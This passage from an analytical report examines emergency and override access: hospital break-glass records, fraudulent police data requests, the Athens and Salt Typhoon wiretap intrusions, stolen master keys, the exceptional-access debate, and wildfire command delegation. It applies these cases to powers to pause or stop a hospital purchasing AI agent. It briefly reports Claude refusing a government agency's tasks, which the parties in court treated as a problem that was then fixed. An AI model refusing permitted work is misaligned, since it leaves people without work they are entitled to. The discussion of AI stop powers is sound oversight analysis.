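Nobody knows how overrides affected patients' health, because none of the record studies compared patients whose doctors could override with patients whose doctors could not. The nearest thing to evidence is the opinion of the people who use the systems. Hystad surveyed one panel of clinical users and another of system administrators using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer several rounds of questionnaires and see the results develop. Hystad concluded that extensive use of exceptions was necessary to protect patients. Clinicians are well placed to judge this, but they also have an interest in convenient access.

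The Paterson study at least measured whether overrides saved time, which could matter to a patient. It found that 27% saved none, so the other 73% presumably saved some, and in an emergency department some of those minutes may have been important. But the study did not establish how many patients needed the drug that quickly, or how many received a wrong drug because no pharmacist had checked.

Giving doctors access to a record may not lead them to open it or improve the patient's care. Mullins, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Use of My Health Record by Clinicians in the Emergency Department*, studied the use of Australia's national record system at one Melbourne emergency department. About 90% of Australians had a record in the system by early 2019, and staff could reach it with a click from the patient's hospital file. They opened it in only 19.6% of 47,266 visits in 2019 and 2020. Pharmacists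 accounted for most of this use, and doctors opened the record in fewer than 3% of visits. Mullins and colleagues note that some visits, such as those for a broken finger, may not require a medical history, and that opening a record does not mean its contents affected the patient's care.

These were ordinary accesses, so the figures cannot show how useful an override is when a doctor needs one. A few vital uses could justify allowing overrides. A doctor who discovers an allergy in time might save a life, but in the log that access would look the same as the thousands that made no difference.

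Harm from refusing access is even harder to find, because a hospital that always allows an override can't observe what would have happened without one. The abandoned attempts in Porto were a rare chance to look for such harm. Researchers could have sampled the 2,537 and asked whether the user had needed the report, whether they got the information another way, and whether the patient's treatment suffered. Ferreira and colleagues used only the logs, and recommended interviews and focus groups as the next step.

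### How many were unjustified?

There is no good estimate of how often overrides were justified for patient records. Getting one would require checking a sample of overrides against the patients' care. Røstad and Edsberg's logs recorded how often staff used the exception. The Porto logs recorded users' reasons, but the researchers did not test whether those reasons were true. Paterson and colleagues' figure of 27% is for drugs, and it measures whether the override was needed to save time. A nurse in a hurry can reasonably use an override that proves unnecessary, since nobody knows beforehand how quickly the pharmacist will respond.

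About a quarter of breaches of patient data come from employees opening records without authority, according to research cited in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Melanie Fontes Rainer, as director of the US office that enforces HIPAA, called such snooping "a recurring issue across the health care industry", The Hospitalist reported. But much of this access needs no override, because many hospitals give staff wide permissions. We therefore can't tell from this figure what share of overrides are improper.

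How hospitals look for misuse also affects what they find. Fabbri and LeFevre wrote in 2011 that hospitals commonly searched their logs by hand after a complaint, or monitored the records of prominent patients. Neither method would catch a clerk who looked up a neighbour unless the neighbour became suspicious.

Software could widen the search for misuse, but its accuracy on real overrides is unproven. Yeng and colleagues compared several machine-learning methods for telling malicious access from ordinary access, and in their best set-up 99.8% of the alerts were correct. But the logs were simulated, so the researchers already knew which accesses were malicious. In a real hospital, someone would have to work that out first. The 2026 study *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* lists a lack of validated metrics among the gaps in early research on detecting misuse.

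### Did review change behaviour?

A trial at a large American academic medical centre provides much better evidence here. From January to July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to see. Jiang and colleagues report that the centre randomly selected 219 of them to receive an email the same night. The email said that the system had identified them opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

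| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |

The medical centre later verified that all the accesses were breaches. It disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning worked without any actual punishment, though many of the warned employees probably expected to be punished if they carried on. In the deterrence formula, the email would have raised their estimate of the chance of getting caught, whatever the true chance was.

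In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat accesses involved the same patient as the first violation, as did all four in the warned group. The trial therefore shows mainly that a warning stops people from going back to a record they have already snooped in. Only 13 repeat accesses, all in the unwarned group, involved a different patient, which is too few to show much about whether a warning stops people from snooping on someone new. The trial also could not test whether monitoring deters a first offence, because everyone in it had already committed one.

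The published report also appears to contain errors. It calls the trial nonrandomised but describes random selection, and MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, calls it randomised. The statistics paragraph describes an unrelated comparison of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, presumably from another paper. The registry names Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring, as lead sponsor, and Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* identifies one of the three authors as the company's chief executive and co-founder. An independent replication would be useful. Still, a gap between 2% and 40% is too large to attribute to chance, and a mislabelled design would not create it.

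The trial studied employees whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening a record without an apparent reason, not people who had used break-glass access. The system turned out to be right about all 444. Many people who use an override do have a good reason, and an email hinting at a privacy violation could make them hesitate the next time a patient needs help. A neutral message saying that a manager will review the override might avoid this. Nobody has tested whether it would deter snoopers as well.

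Sending the warnings quickly may have been important to their effect. Among unwarned employees, 27% of the repeat accesses came within ten days of the first, so a monthly review would have come too late to prevent many of them. The centre could send its warnings the same night because software had already flagged the accesses. The Norwegian hospital, where staff opened about half the records through exceptions, would have had to send tens of thousands of emails, mostly to people whose reasons it did not know.

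Evidence on punishment is weaker. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed employees at one medical centre in Taiwan about monitoring, sanctions and their intention to follow the privacy rules. The more closely employees felt the hospital was monitoring them, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to comply. Monitoring may partly deter people in the same way as the threat of punishment, but the survey used a convenience sample and measured stated intentions, which may differ from what employees actually do.

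Norway also involves patients in the review. When health services share records, staff must register their name, workplace and reason for access, and patients can see who has opened their information, according to Helsenorge's *What does 'sharing health information' mean?*. A patient may recognise an ex-husband's new partner in the log, a connection a hospital reviewer would have no way of knowing about. But a patient may not recognise the name of a laboratory doctor who had every reason to look. A trial is still needed to show whether the prospect of patients reading the log deters staff.

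### Abuse or badly drawn permissions?

Staff in Norway and Porto most likely overrode so often because their normal permissions didn't fit their work. Curiosity is unlikely to explain why staff needed exceptions to open half of 100,000 records. In many of the reasons they typed, Porto staff said they had ordered the test themselves. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the law may not match how care works. If so, the hospital could not solve the whole problem by editing its list.

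Norway tried to solve this with decision-based access, which its requirements have called for since 2001. A recorded decision about a patient's care opens the record to the staff who need it. For example, a decision to operate could open the record to the surgical team. The simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* suggested that this would probably reduce the audit problem and save staff considerable time.

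At Sørlandet Hospital, which used decision-based access, Hystad found less improvement than that. Hystad combined the Delphi survey with reports from the record database for August and September 2013. Staff still used exceptions extensively, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted. The proposed improvements included more training, rules that follow the course of treatment more closely, and exceptions that are easier to use. Easier exceptions would save clinicians time but make the logs longer.

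Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, based the access rules at Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires on a qualitative study of its users, then classified the accesses that fell outside those rules. A hospital that did this regularly could use its override log to correct its normal rules. Jung and colleagues' review includes an American example in which pharmacists reviewed the override policy for medicine cabinets and raised the number of drugs that staff could take by override from 80 to 106. The number of cabinet settings that specialists had to maintain fell from 5,600 to 541.

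Abuse can still occur where permissions are badly drawn, and it is harder to find. A snooper in Porto could have claimed urgency and gone unnoticed among more than a thousand colleagues' overrides that gave the same reason. Reviewers are more likely to find abuse if they look at patterns instead of single entries. One such pattern is someone repeatedly opening the record of a patient they aren't treating, which accounted for 96% of the repeat accesses by unwarned staff in the email trial.

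Widening the permissions would remove many unnecessary overrides, but it would also remove the warning and the request for a reason. Before May 2009, unauthorised staff in Porto opened genetic reports 842 times without being asked for a reason.

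## How have attackers abused emergency and third-party access?

Attackers have posed as police officers, taken over a telephone company's wiretapping function and stolen keys that worked on many customers' systems. Most were outsiders with little reason to fear the audits and sackings that might deter hospital staff. In several cases the access worked as designed, but an attacker was using it.

### Fake police requests

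When police believe that a life is in danger, they can ask a technology company for a customer's data without a court order. These emergency data requests skip the usual checks on whether a request is legitimate, according to the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024). US law allows companies to answer them but does not require it. Refusing a genuine request may contribute to a death, so a company's staff have a strong reason to comply.

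Criminals break into real police or government email accounts and use them to send requests for user data. Krebs on Security, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, described the method in March 2022 as "terrifying and highly effective". Hackers linked to the group Lapsus$ had already used it to get user data from Apple, Meta and Discord, according to Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*.

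By November 2024, when the FBI issued its warning, criminals were selling the method to one another. One seller offered government email accounts, advice on making the request, and real stolen subpoenas to copy. Another claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries, and a third charged $100 for lessons. Criminals had also told companies that someone would "suffer greatly or die" unless they handed over the data immediately. Sellers exaggerate, and the warning gives no figure for how many requests succeeded.

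PayPal refused a fraudulent request that included a case number and a legal code and claimed to concern an investigation into child trafficking. The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and for legal codes that don't match the country the request comes from. It also recommends contacting both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Contacting the authority matters more, because a reply to a hacked account goes to the hacker.

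The company also has to look up the authority's phone number itself. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) warns that scammers often fake the phone numbers and names of real officials. The bureau received nearly 61,000 complaints about such scams between January 2025 and July 2026. Those scams target the public, but a faked number would also fool a purchasing manager who trusted the number on the screen.

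The problem continued after the warnings, and in September 2026 the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a real government agency's email domain. Martin reports that the fraudsters seem to have chosen wealthy customers, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. According to notices sent to customers, the data included passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories. Revolut blocked the address once it detected the fraud but could not recover the passport copies.

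These frauds are the closest precedent for the regional team's call at 02:30. In both cases, a company hears from an outside body with real authority about an emergency the company cannot see, and it has little time to check. An attacker who had taken over the regional team's email account could truthfully write that patients might die.

### Checking the police

Some companies now pay a specialist to check the requests. One such specialist, Kodex, runs a portal that police use to send requests to its client companies. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that Kodex had handled nearly 1,600 emergency requests in a year and that about 30% had failed a second round of checks. Some of those were probably genuine requests with poor paperwork, so 30% is not an estimate of the fraud rate. Kodex had also suspended almost 4,000 police users.

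When companies share a portal, one that becomes suspicious of a requester can help protect the others, but an impostor who gets an account can send requests to all of them. In September 2025, Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account in its own portal for police requests. Google disabled the account and said no one had used it to request data.

Large companies struggle to check emergency requests carefully because they receive so many. Verizon received more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day. The hospital group might get one a year, so it can call back every time, but an on-call manager who has never seen a genuine request has nothing to compare a false one with.

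### The Athens wiretaps

From the summer of 2004 until March 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister and several cabinet ministers. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case. All the victims were customers of Vodafone Greece, which used telephone exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson.

A lawful wiretap on these exchanges needed two pieces of software. A management program recorded the authorised taps and passed them to the exchange, where a separate function copied the calls. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but a routine upgrade in 2003 had installed the copying function. The intruders installed hidden software that switched on this function and sent the copied calls to a set of prepaid phones. Without the management program, Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to compare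 with the active ones.

In January 2005 the intruders made a mistake when updating their software, and some customers' text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the hidden code in March. Vodafone quickly had the code removed, which alerted the intruders before the authorities could trace the prepaid phones.

The developer of an agent platform could repeat Ericsson's part in this. If it ships an override function to every customer, some will never set up the approvals and logs meant to accompany it, but an attacker could still switch the function on.

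### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, had broken into American telecommunications companies. The White House eventually counted nine such companies. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires telecommunications companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2024 that the hackers might have reached the systems used for these wiretaps.

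The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed part of that report in November. In a joint statement, they said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The information about these requests could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it may reveal which of its agents the US is watching.

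The joint statement did not establish that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls, though many reports say they did. An August 2025 advisory from the US and its allies instead describes the hackers exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment. Poor control of ordinary access made the intrusions worse. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said that at one company a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers.

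CALEA requires a telephone company employee to take part in activating a wiretap inside the company's premises. This resembles the supervised intermediary that could suspend the hospital's agent, and it protects well against police who want to tap a phone without permission. But it does not protect the records of existing wiretaps from someone already inside the network. An intermediary for AI agents would hold similar records, such as which agents are under investigation and which credentials can stop them.

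### One key for many locks

Firefighters in many cities carry keys that work in every building of a certain type, so they don't have to find the caretaker during a fire. In 2012 a *New York Post* reporter bought a set of New York's emergency and service keys for $150 from a retired locksmith who had advertised them on eBay. According to the newspaper, the keys could control lifts in most of the city's tall buildings and open subway gates and electrical panels.

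Copying such a key leaves no trace, and the only way to cancel a copy is to change the locks. Sometimes a thief can make a copy from a photograph alone. After *The Washington Post* published a photograph of the master keys that US airport screeners use to open luggage, hobbyists worked out their shapes and in 2015 posted files for printing copies.

A digital master key is easier to cancel, as the US Treasury found in December 2024. Its staff received technical support through a service from BeyondTrust, a security company, which let support workers control their computers remotely. Hackers stole a key that BeyondTrust used to secure the service, so they could override its security, enter some Treasury workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, but China denied involvement.

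BeyondTrust noticed suspicious activity early in December, revoked the key, and told the Treasury on 8 December. It counted 17 affected customers. Revoking the key was faster than changing every lock in New York would be, but the hackers had already read the documents. The Treasury's own passwords did not protect it, because the stolen key belonged to its supplier. A hosting company that could pause agents for hundreds of hospitals would expose its customers to the same risk.

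### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Customers may also distrust a supplier that hasn't been hacked. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, partly out of concern that the company might interfere with Claude. Nobody has shown that Anthropic ever did so.

The department had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned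 a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, and that the company had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its limits.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. The Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No one disputed the evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model on the department's systems. A deployed model does not change, and a new version must replace it completely after cloud companies and the department have tested it.

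The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. The federal court for the Northern District of California replied that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having publicly disagreed with the department. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

The department won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The California case concerned a law about adversaries, but this ruling relied on a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told the appeals court it had no "kill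 switch". According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals of government tasks. Both sides discussed a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deceptive, subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

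America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* clearly presents the government's argument that a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The hospital group should think about its own suppliers in this way. But the usual remedies are to test updates and keep a second supplier ready, and the California judge found no evidence in the record that the department had seriously considered milder measures. The appeals court, however, thought Hegseth was entitled to end the relationship completely.

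*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. The exclusion upheld in Washington stands for now, while the California court has set aside the other one.

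The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. A developer that kept that ability for models on military systems would have the power that the department accused Anthropic of having.

### Keys under doormats

Computer scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone can give the authorities access that criminals cannot use. Most of the debate has been about encryption. In 2014 and 2015, FBI director James Comey warned that investigators with valid warrants increasingly could not read suspects' messages or open their phones, and he asked for a form of access usually called exceptional access.

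Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), a group of 15 security experts, replied in *Keys Under Doormats*. They made three main technical objections.

First, exceptional access would undo good security practice. Modern messaging systems use a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so an attacker who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. A system that lets police read old messages has to keep those keys, or another key that can recover them.

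The second objection is that exceptional access adds complexity. Every new feature can interact with the others in ways that create flaws, and this one would be particularly hard to test because police would use it in secret. The paper cites the Athens wiretaps as one example.

The third is that whoever holds the keys becomes a target. The paper cites the theft of millions of personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, which had become public shortly before. The experts doubted that an agency unable to protect its own staff's files could protect the keys to everybody's messages.

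They also asked which governments would get access. A company that unlocks phones for American police will find it hard to refuse police in every other country where it sells phones.

### Attempts at safer access

Several designers have tried to meet these objections. The oldest idea is to split the key, so that no single holder can use it. Suppose there are three holders, and in a given year each has a 5% chance of losing their part to a thief. If any two parts are enough, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets in is

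3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Splitting the key can even make it easier to use in an emergency. If each holder has a 20% chance of not answering the phone, a single holder will answer 80% of the time, but at least two of the three will answer about 90% of the time. Requiring all three would cut the risk of theft to about 0.01%, but somebody would fail to answer almost half the time.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the key holders would be compromised independently. Three holders who use the same remote-support company could all lose their keys in one theft, and a convincing false request could fool all three. Splitting a key also doesn't protect the rest of the system. The US government's Clipper chip of 1993 divided each chip's key between two agencies, but Matt Blaze found in 1994 that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption.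 In Athens, the intruders bypassed the management program.

Another approach is to make each use expensive. In *Crypto Crumple Zones*, Wright and Varia (2018) proposed encryption that a government could break only by solving huge computing puzzles. They estimated an initial cost of $100 million to several billion dollars, and then $1,000 to $1 million per message. Those prices would prevent mass surveillance and keep out most criminals, but a rich hostile state could afford them.

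*Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (Savage, 2018) proposes limiting access through time and physical effort instead of money. Police would need to keep the phone in their possession for a period such as three days before it released its passcode. A remote hacker could not do that to a million phones. This is a sensible protection for evidence in a locked phone, but a three-day wait is useless to someone trying to stop an agent before 04:00.

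*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) proposes using a public ledger to make abuse visible. Police could decrypt a message only after recording the request on the ledger, which would let the public see how often they used the power without learning whom they were investigating. The scheme is feasible for messages sent after the authorities obtain a warrant, but for older messages it needs cryptography that is not yet practical. Green also co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, so he has worked on both sides of this debate.

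A ledger can show a suspicious number of requests, but a fake request sent from a real police account would look like any other entry. Someone would have to check further, for example by calling the police force, to find out that nobody there had sent it.

### Does the argument apply to stopping an agent?

Only some of the objections to exceptional access carry over to a power to stop an AI agent.

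| Objection | Reading encrypted data | Stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system must keep keys it would otherwise delete | Yes, and a thief can read old messages | No, because a stop reveals nothing |
| Extra features bring extra flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Whoever holds the keys becomes a target | Yes | Yes |
| Many governments will demand access | Yes | Yes |
| Secret use is hard to test and check | Yes | Mostly no, because a stop does not need to be secret |

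The difference in the last row matters a lot in practice. A wiretap is useless if the suspect knows about it, so police cannot alert the suspect. A responder who pauses the purchasing agent can alert the hospital group, the hosting company and the suppliers at once. The group can also rehearse the stop openly. Public logs therefore suit a stop better than the purpose Green and colleagues designed them for.

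Stealing a stop key also does a different kind of harm from stealing a decryption key. Someone who steals a decryption key can copy secrets for months, as the Athens intruders did with phone calls, and nobody can make the information secret again. The hospital group would probably notice a false pause by 04:00 and could reverse it. But a thief who wants to cause disruption needs to succeed only once. A stolen stop key that works for a thousand operators could halt all their agents in the same minute, and revoking the key would not restart them. False stop commands have already halted trains in Poland.

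Splitting the key is more useful for a stop that affects many operators than for a pause of one agent. Few emergencies require halting a thousand hospitals' agents at once, so the extra delay would rarely matter, and the damage from a stolen key would be enormous. For a single agent, the time lost waiting for a second approver may do more harm than the orders missed during a false pause.

The case against exceptional access applies almost in full to the stronger powers over an agent, which are reading its logs and directing it. A thief with the first power could copy secrets unnoticed, and one with the second could spend the hospital group's money. The key that pauses the agent should therefore not unlock either power, even though a single key would be simpler to manage.

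## How do emergency services hand authority to an outside commander?

American wildfire agencies give authority to an outside commander through a signed letter. In it, the official responsible for the land names the commander, the fire and the time command transfers. The official takes the authority back when the team leaves. Research suggests that the command system that uses these letters can coordinate people from many organisations, at least when they have trained for the work. The research offers little evidence on whether the system would stop an impostor or a genuine commander who abused the position.

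### The Incident Command System

The letter is part of the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard way to organise people from different bodies at an emergency. ICS began in FIRESCOPE, a project that local, state and federal agencies started in California in the 1970s. In 1982 those agencies and the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets common standards for American wildfire agencies, adapted it for other kinds of emergency. A presidential directive in 2003 led to the National Incident Management System (NIMS), a national doctrine that now includes ICS.

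The current edition of NIMS dates from October 2017. *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), summarises it for elected and appointed officials who may have to hand over command of an emergency. In May 2026, a council reviewing FEMA proposed keeping the NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026).

The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026) requires every wildfire to have a commander. It is the rulebook for the US Forest Service and the new US Wildland Fire Service. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone qualified for a fire of that complexity takes over. If the fire becomes too complex for the commander's qualifications, the commander keeps managing it within their ability until a replacement arrives.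 Unlike the hospital group at 02:30, a fire therefore has somebody in charge early on even if the responsible official is asleep.

Below the commander, each person reports to one supervisor, so nobody has to choose between conflicting orders. The number of people a supervisor directs is called the span of control. FEMA's guideline is five, but supervisors can depart from it. With five people under each supervisor, a commander could direct 155 people across three levels (5 + 25 + 125) while giving orders directly to only five.

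Agencies also use the same names for jobs, equipment and facilities. An "operations section chief" does the same job in Oregon as in Florida, so an outsider can fill the post without learning the local titles.

When several agencies have authority over the same emergency, such as a fire that spreads from a national forest onto county land, they can form a unified command. Each agency sends a commander to a shared command post, where the commanders agree on one set of objectives and issue one plan. Each agency keeps its legal authority. This avoids a dispute over who is senior, but only if the commanders can agree on what to do.

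### What the letter contains

When the local organisation can't handle a fire, the responsible official (the agency administrator) can bring in an outside incident management team. The team's commander needs a delegation of authority, a written grant of defined powers, though the standards also allow an oral one for smaller grades of fire. FEMA notes that many agencies don't let a commander take over until the written delegation exists.

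The template issued with the federal standards, the National Interagency Fire Center's *Delegation of Authority*, fits on one page.

| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Date | The date of the letter |
| To | The incident commander's name |
| From | The agency administrator or administrators |
| Subject | The incident's number and name |
| Start | The hour and date at which the authority takes effect |
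| Place | The unit of land where the fire began, and any other agencies involved |
| Powers | Full authority over the people, equipment and spending directly associated with the incident |
| Duty | To manage the assigned people and equipment safely, efficiently and effectively |
| Accountability | To the administrators or their designated representative |
| Signatures | Each administrator's signature, name and agency, with the date and time |
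| Acceptance | The commander's signature, with the date and time |

An older federal example, *Sample Delegation/Agency Administrator to IMT*, shows a completed letter. It gives incident commander Bill Jones and his team authority over the Crystal River Fire, which four lightning strikes had started three days earlier, as of 18:00 on 20 May 2005. The administrator then lists priorities, starting with the safety of firefighters and the public and then limiting environmental damage.

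The current letter template has a start time but no end time, and no clause on withdrawing the authority early. If the letter expired automatically, as the pharmacist's permission to pause the purchasing agent did after 60 minutes, it could leave hundreds of firefighters without a commander in the middle of the night. It makes sense for command to end with a handover instead, although somebody has to remember to end it.

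"Full authority" also has limits. The standards call for the delegation to state specific and measurable objectives, constraints and the administrator's own role. The delegation should also settle practical matters such as who deals with new fires nearby, who speaks to the public, and who repairs damage from bulldozers and hoses. Administrators can put some of this in a separate leader's intent document, which was optional in the National Interagency Fire Center's *Sample Delegations of Authority AA to IMT and Leader's Intent* (2023).

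FEMA's sample letter makes the outside team responsible for objectives, strategy and tactics only within ten miles of the incident. It also makes the commander accountable for the "return to local forces", so from the start the commander has a duty to give the authority back.

### Passing command

Under the federal standards, the local organisation keeps command until its people have briefed their counterparts on the incoming team, the administrator has signed the letter delegating authority, and the transfer time that both sides agreed on has arrived. Until then, crews take orders from the local commander.

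The National Interagency Fire Center's *Agency Administrator/Bureau Representative Briefing to Incident Management Team* outlines the briefing in detail. The administrator presents the objectives and the reasons for them, and local fire managers describe the fire, the weather and the land. The team then splits into groups by job, and each group gets a written package and an oral briefing. The commander's package includes the delegation of authority, maps, a contact list and the plan for evacuating injured people. In the oral briefing, the commander learns the financial limits and sets up daily calls with the administrator.

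Much of the outline covers information that a competent outsider could not guess. The operations group hears about local hazards, such as old mines and asbestos, and where bulldozers may not go. The air operations group hears about military airspace and where aircraft must not drop fire retardant. The firefighters at Lac-Mégantic lacked this kind of information about the train's brakes.

At the agreed time, everyone working on the fire hears about the change over the command radio channels. The standards recommend making the change at the start of an operational period, which is the time each plan covers, usually 12 to 24 hours.

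Even a planned change of command puts firefighters at greater risk. NWCG's *Transfer of Command* warns that the risk rises significantly, whatever the size of the fire. Incoming crews may get a poor briefing or none. The first crews on the scene may never have checked in, so the new commander may not know how many there are or where they are working. Radio channels can become overloaded, and some people may not know who is in command. NWCG therefore advises firefighters to stay in contact with their original supervisor while they establish contact with the new one. The document gives no figures for the increase in risk, but these causes would apply to almost any hurried change of command.

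### Limits and reporting duties

The commander runs the response within overall terms set by the administrators. For any fire that escapes the first response, the administrators publish a decision that sets out the strategy, the planning area and the estimated final cost. The commander's objectives and tactics must be consistent with this decision and the delegation.

The administrators who granted the commander's authority must decide again in certain situations, such as when the fire leaves the planning area, costs are heading above the estimate, or the incident becomes too complex for the team in charge. Even without such an event, they normally reassess the decision at least every 14 days.

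The Forest Service also requires the officials who approve these decisions to hold one of three grades of qualification, and only the highest covers the most complex fires. Seniority alone is not enough, which is sensible because the official has to judge whether a stranger's plan is reasonable.

Several people on the fire report to the administrator's land agency instead of the commander. Resource advisors, who may work on the fireline, watch for damage to wildlife, water supplies and archaeological sites. The administrator can send a representative to the team's planning meetings and assign an incident business advisor to oversee spending. For a large fire, a status report on the previous day is due by 02:00 Mountain Time every night until the fire is contained or controlled.

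These arrangements let the administrator discover a problem while there is still time to correct it. The purchasing manager reviewed the pharmacist's override the next morning, when it was too late to correct. The arrangements also take a lot of staff time, which is easier to justify for a fire that burns for three weeks than for an emergency that is over by morning.

### Giving the authority back

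Before a team leaves a fire, the administrator must approve the date and time at which command returns to the local unit or passes to another team. The transfer plan should cover the work still to do, the remaining crews and equipment, local hazards, radio frequencies and outstanding payments. A form from southern Oregon, RVFCA's *Delegation Of Authority* (2021), includes a process for closing out the document and returning command to the county or another local body. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable process.

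Before the team leaves, the administrator gives its commander a written evaluation. A final version, which covers matters such as lost property and unpaid claims, should follow within 60 days. The administrator judges performance mainly against the delegation, the published decision and the administrator's other written directions.

This gives the reviewer a much easier job than the hospital reviewers had. The Porto logs recorded that a doctor had claimed urgency, but nobody had written down beforehand what the doctor was supposed to do. An administrator can compare the commander's actions with a page of instructions that both of them accepted. The method still depends on the instructions being specific, because it would be hard to show that a commander had failed to follow an instruction such as "be efficient".

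### How responders recognise outsiders

Much of the work of recognising outsiders happens before an emergency, when states, counties and agencies sign mutual-aid agreements that set out who may help whom and on what terms. The largest is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement between states that Congress has ratified. According to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Incident Management System (NIMS)* (2026), it provides for mutual assistance in disasters that the affected state's governor has declared. It also settles liability and repayment in advance, two questions that could otherwise delay help for days.

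Individual responders carry credentials, documents that show who they are and what job they are qualified to do. The qualification matters as much as the identity, because a genuine firefighter may not be fit to command a large fire. The organisers of the response may also issue incident-specific badges that give access to the site. All responders, whichever agency they come from, must check in on arrival before receiving an assignment.

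FEMA's doctrine is also that people and equipment should deploy only when the appropriate authorities request and dispatch them. FEMA discourages turning up uninvited, known as self-dispatch, because unrequested helpers overburden the people in charge and make it harder to keep track of everyone.

The rule also helps security. If every legitimate arrival matches a request, an impostor needs both a convincing badge and a place on the list of people who were sent for. The person at the check-in desk can compare the badge with the list without judging whether the stranger seems trustworthy. An attacker could still get past this check by breaking into the system that records the requests, or by stealing the identity of someone who is on the way.

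The regional emergency team would have failed this test because nobody with authority at the hospital group had asked for its help. A mutual-aid agreement could have named the team in advance and defined what counted as a request.

Outside responders are hardest to verify in the first hours, when help may be needed most. Crews may start work before a check-in desk is set up, as NWCG's warning about handovers implies. The first commander may have to accept people based on their uniforms and fire engine.

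### Does the system coordinate people?

The best-known study in favour of ICS is *The Incident Command System* by Bigley and Roberts (2001). They wanted to know how such a bureaucratic system could cope with volatile emergencies, since organisation theorists generally expect rigid hierarchies to adapt badly. They started without a hypothesis and based their explanation on what they found in one fire department that used ICS.

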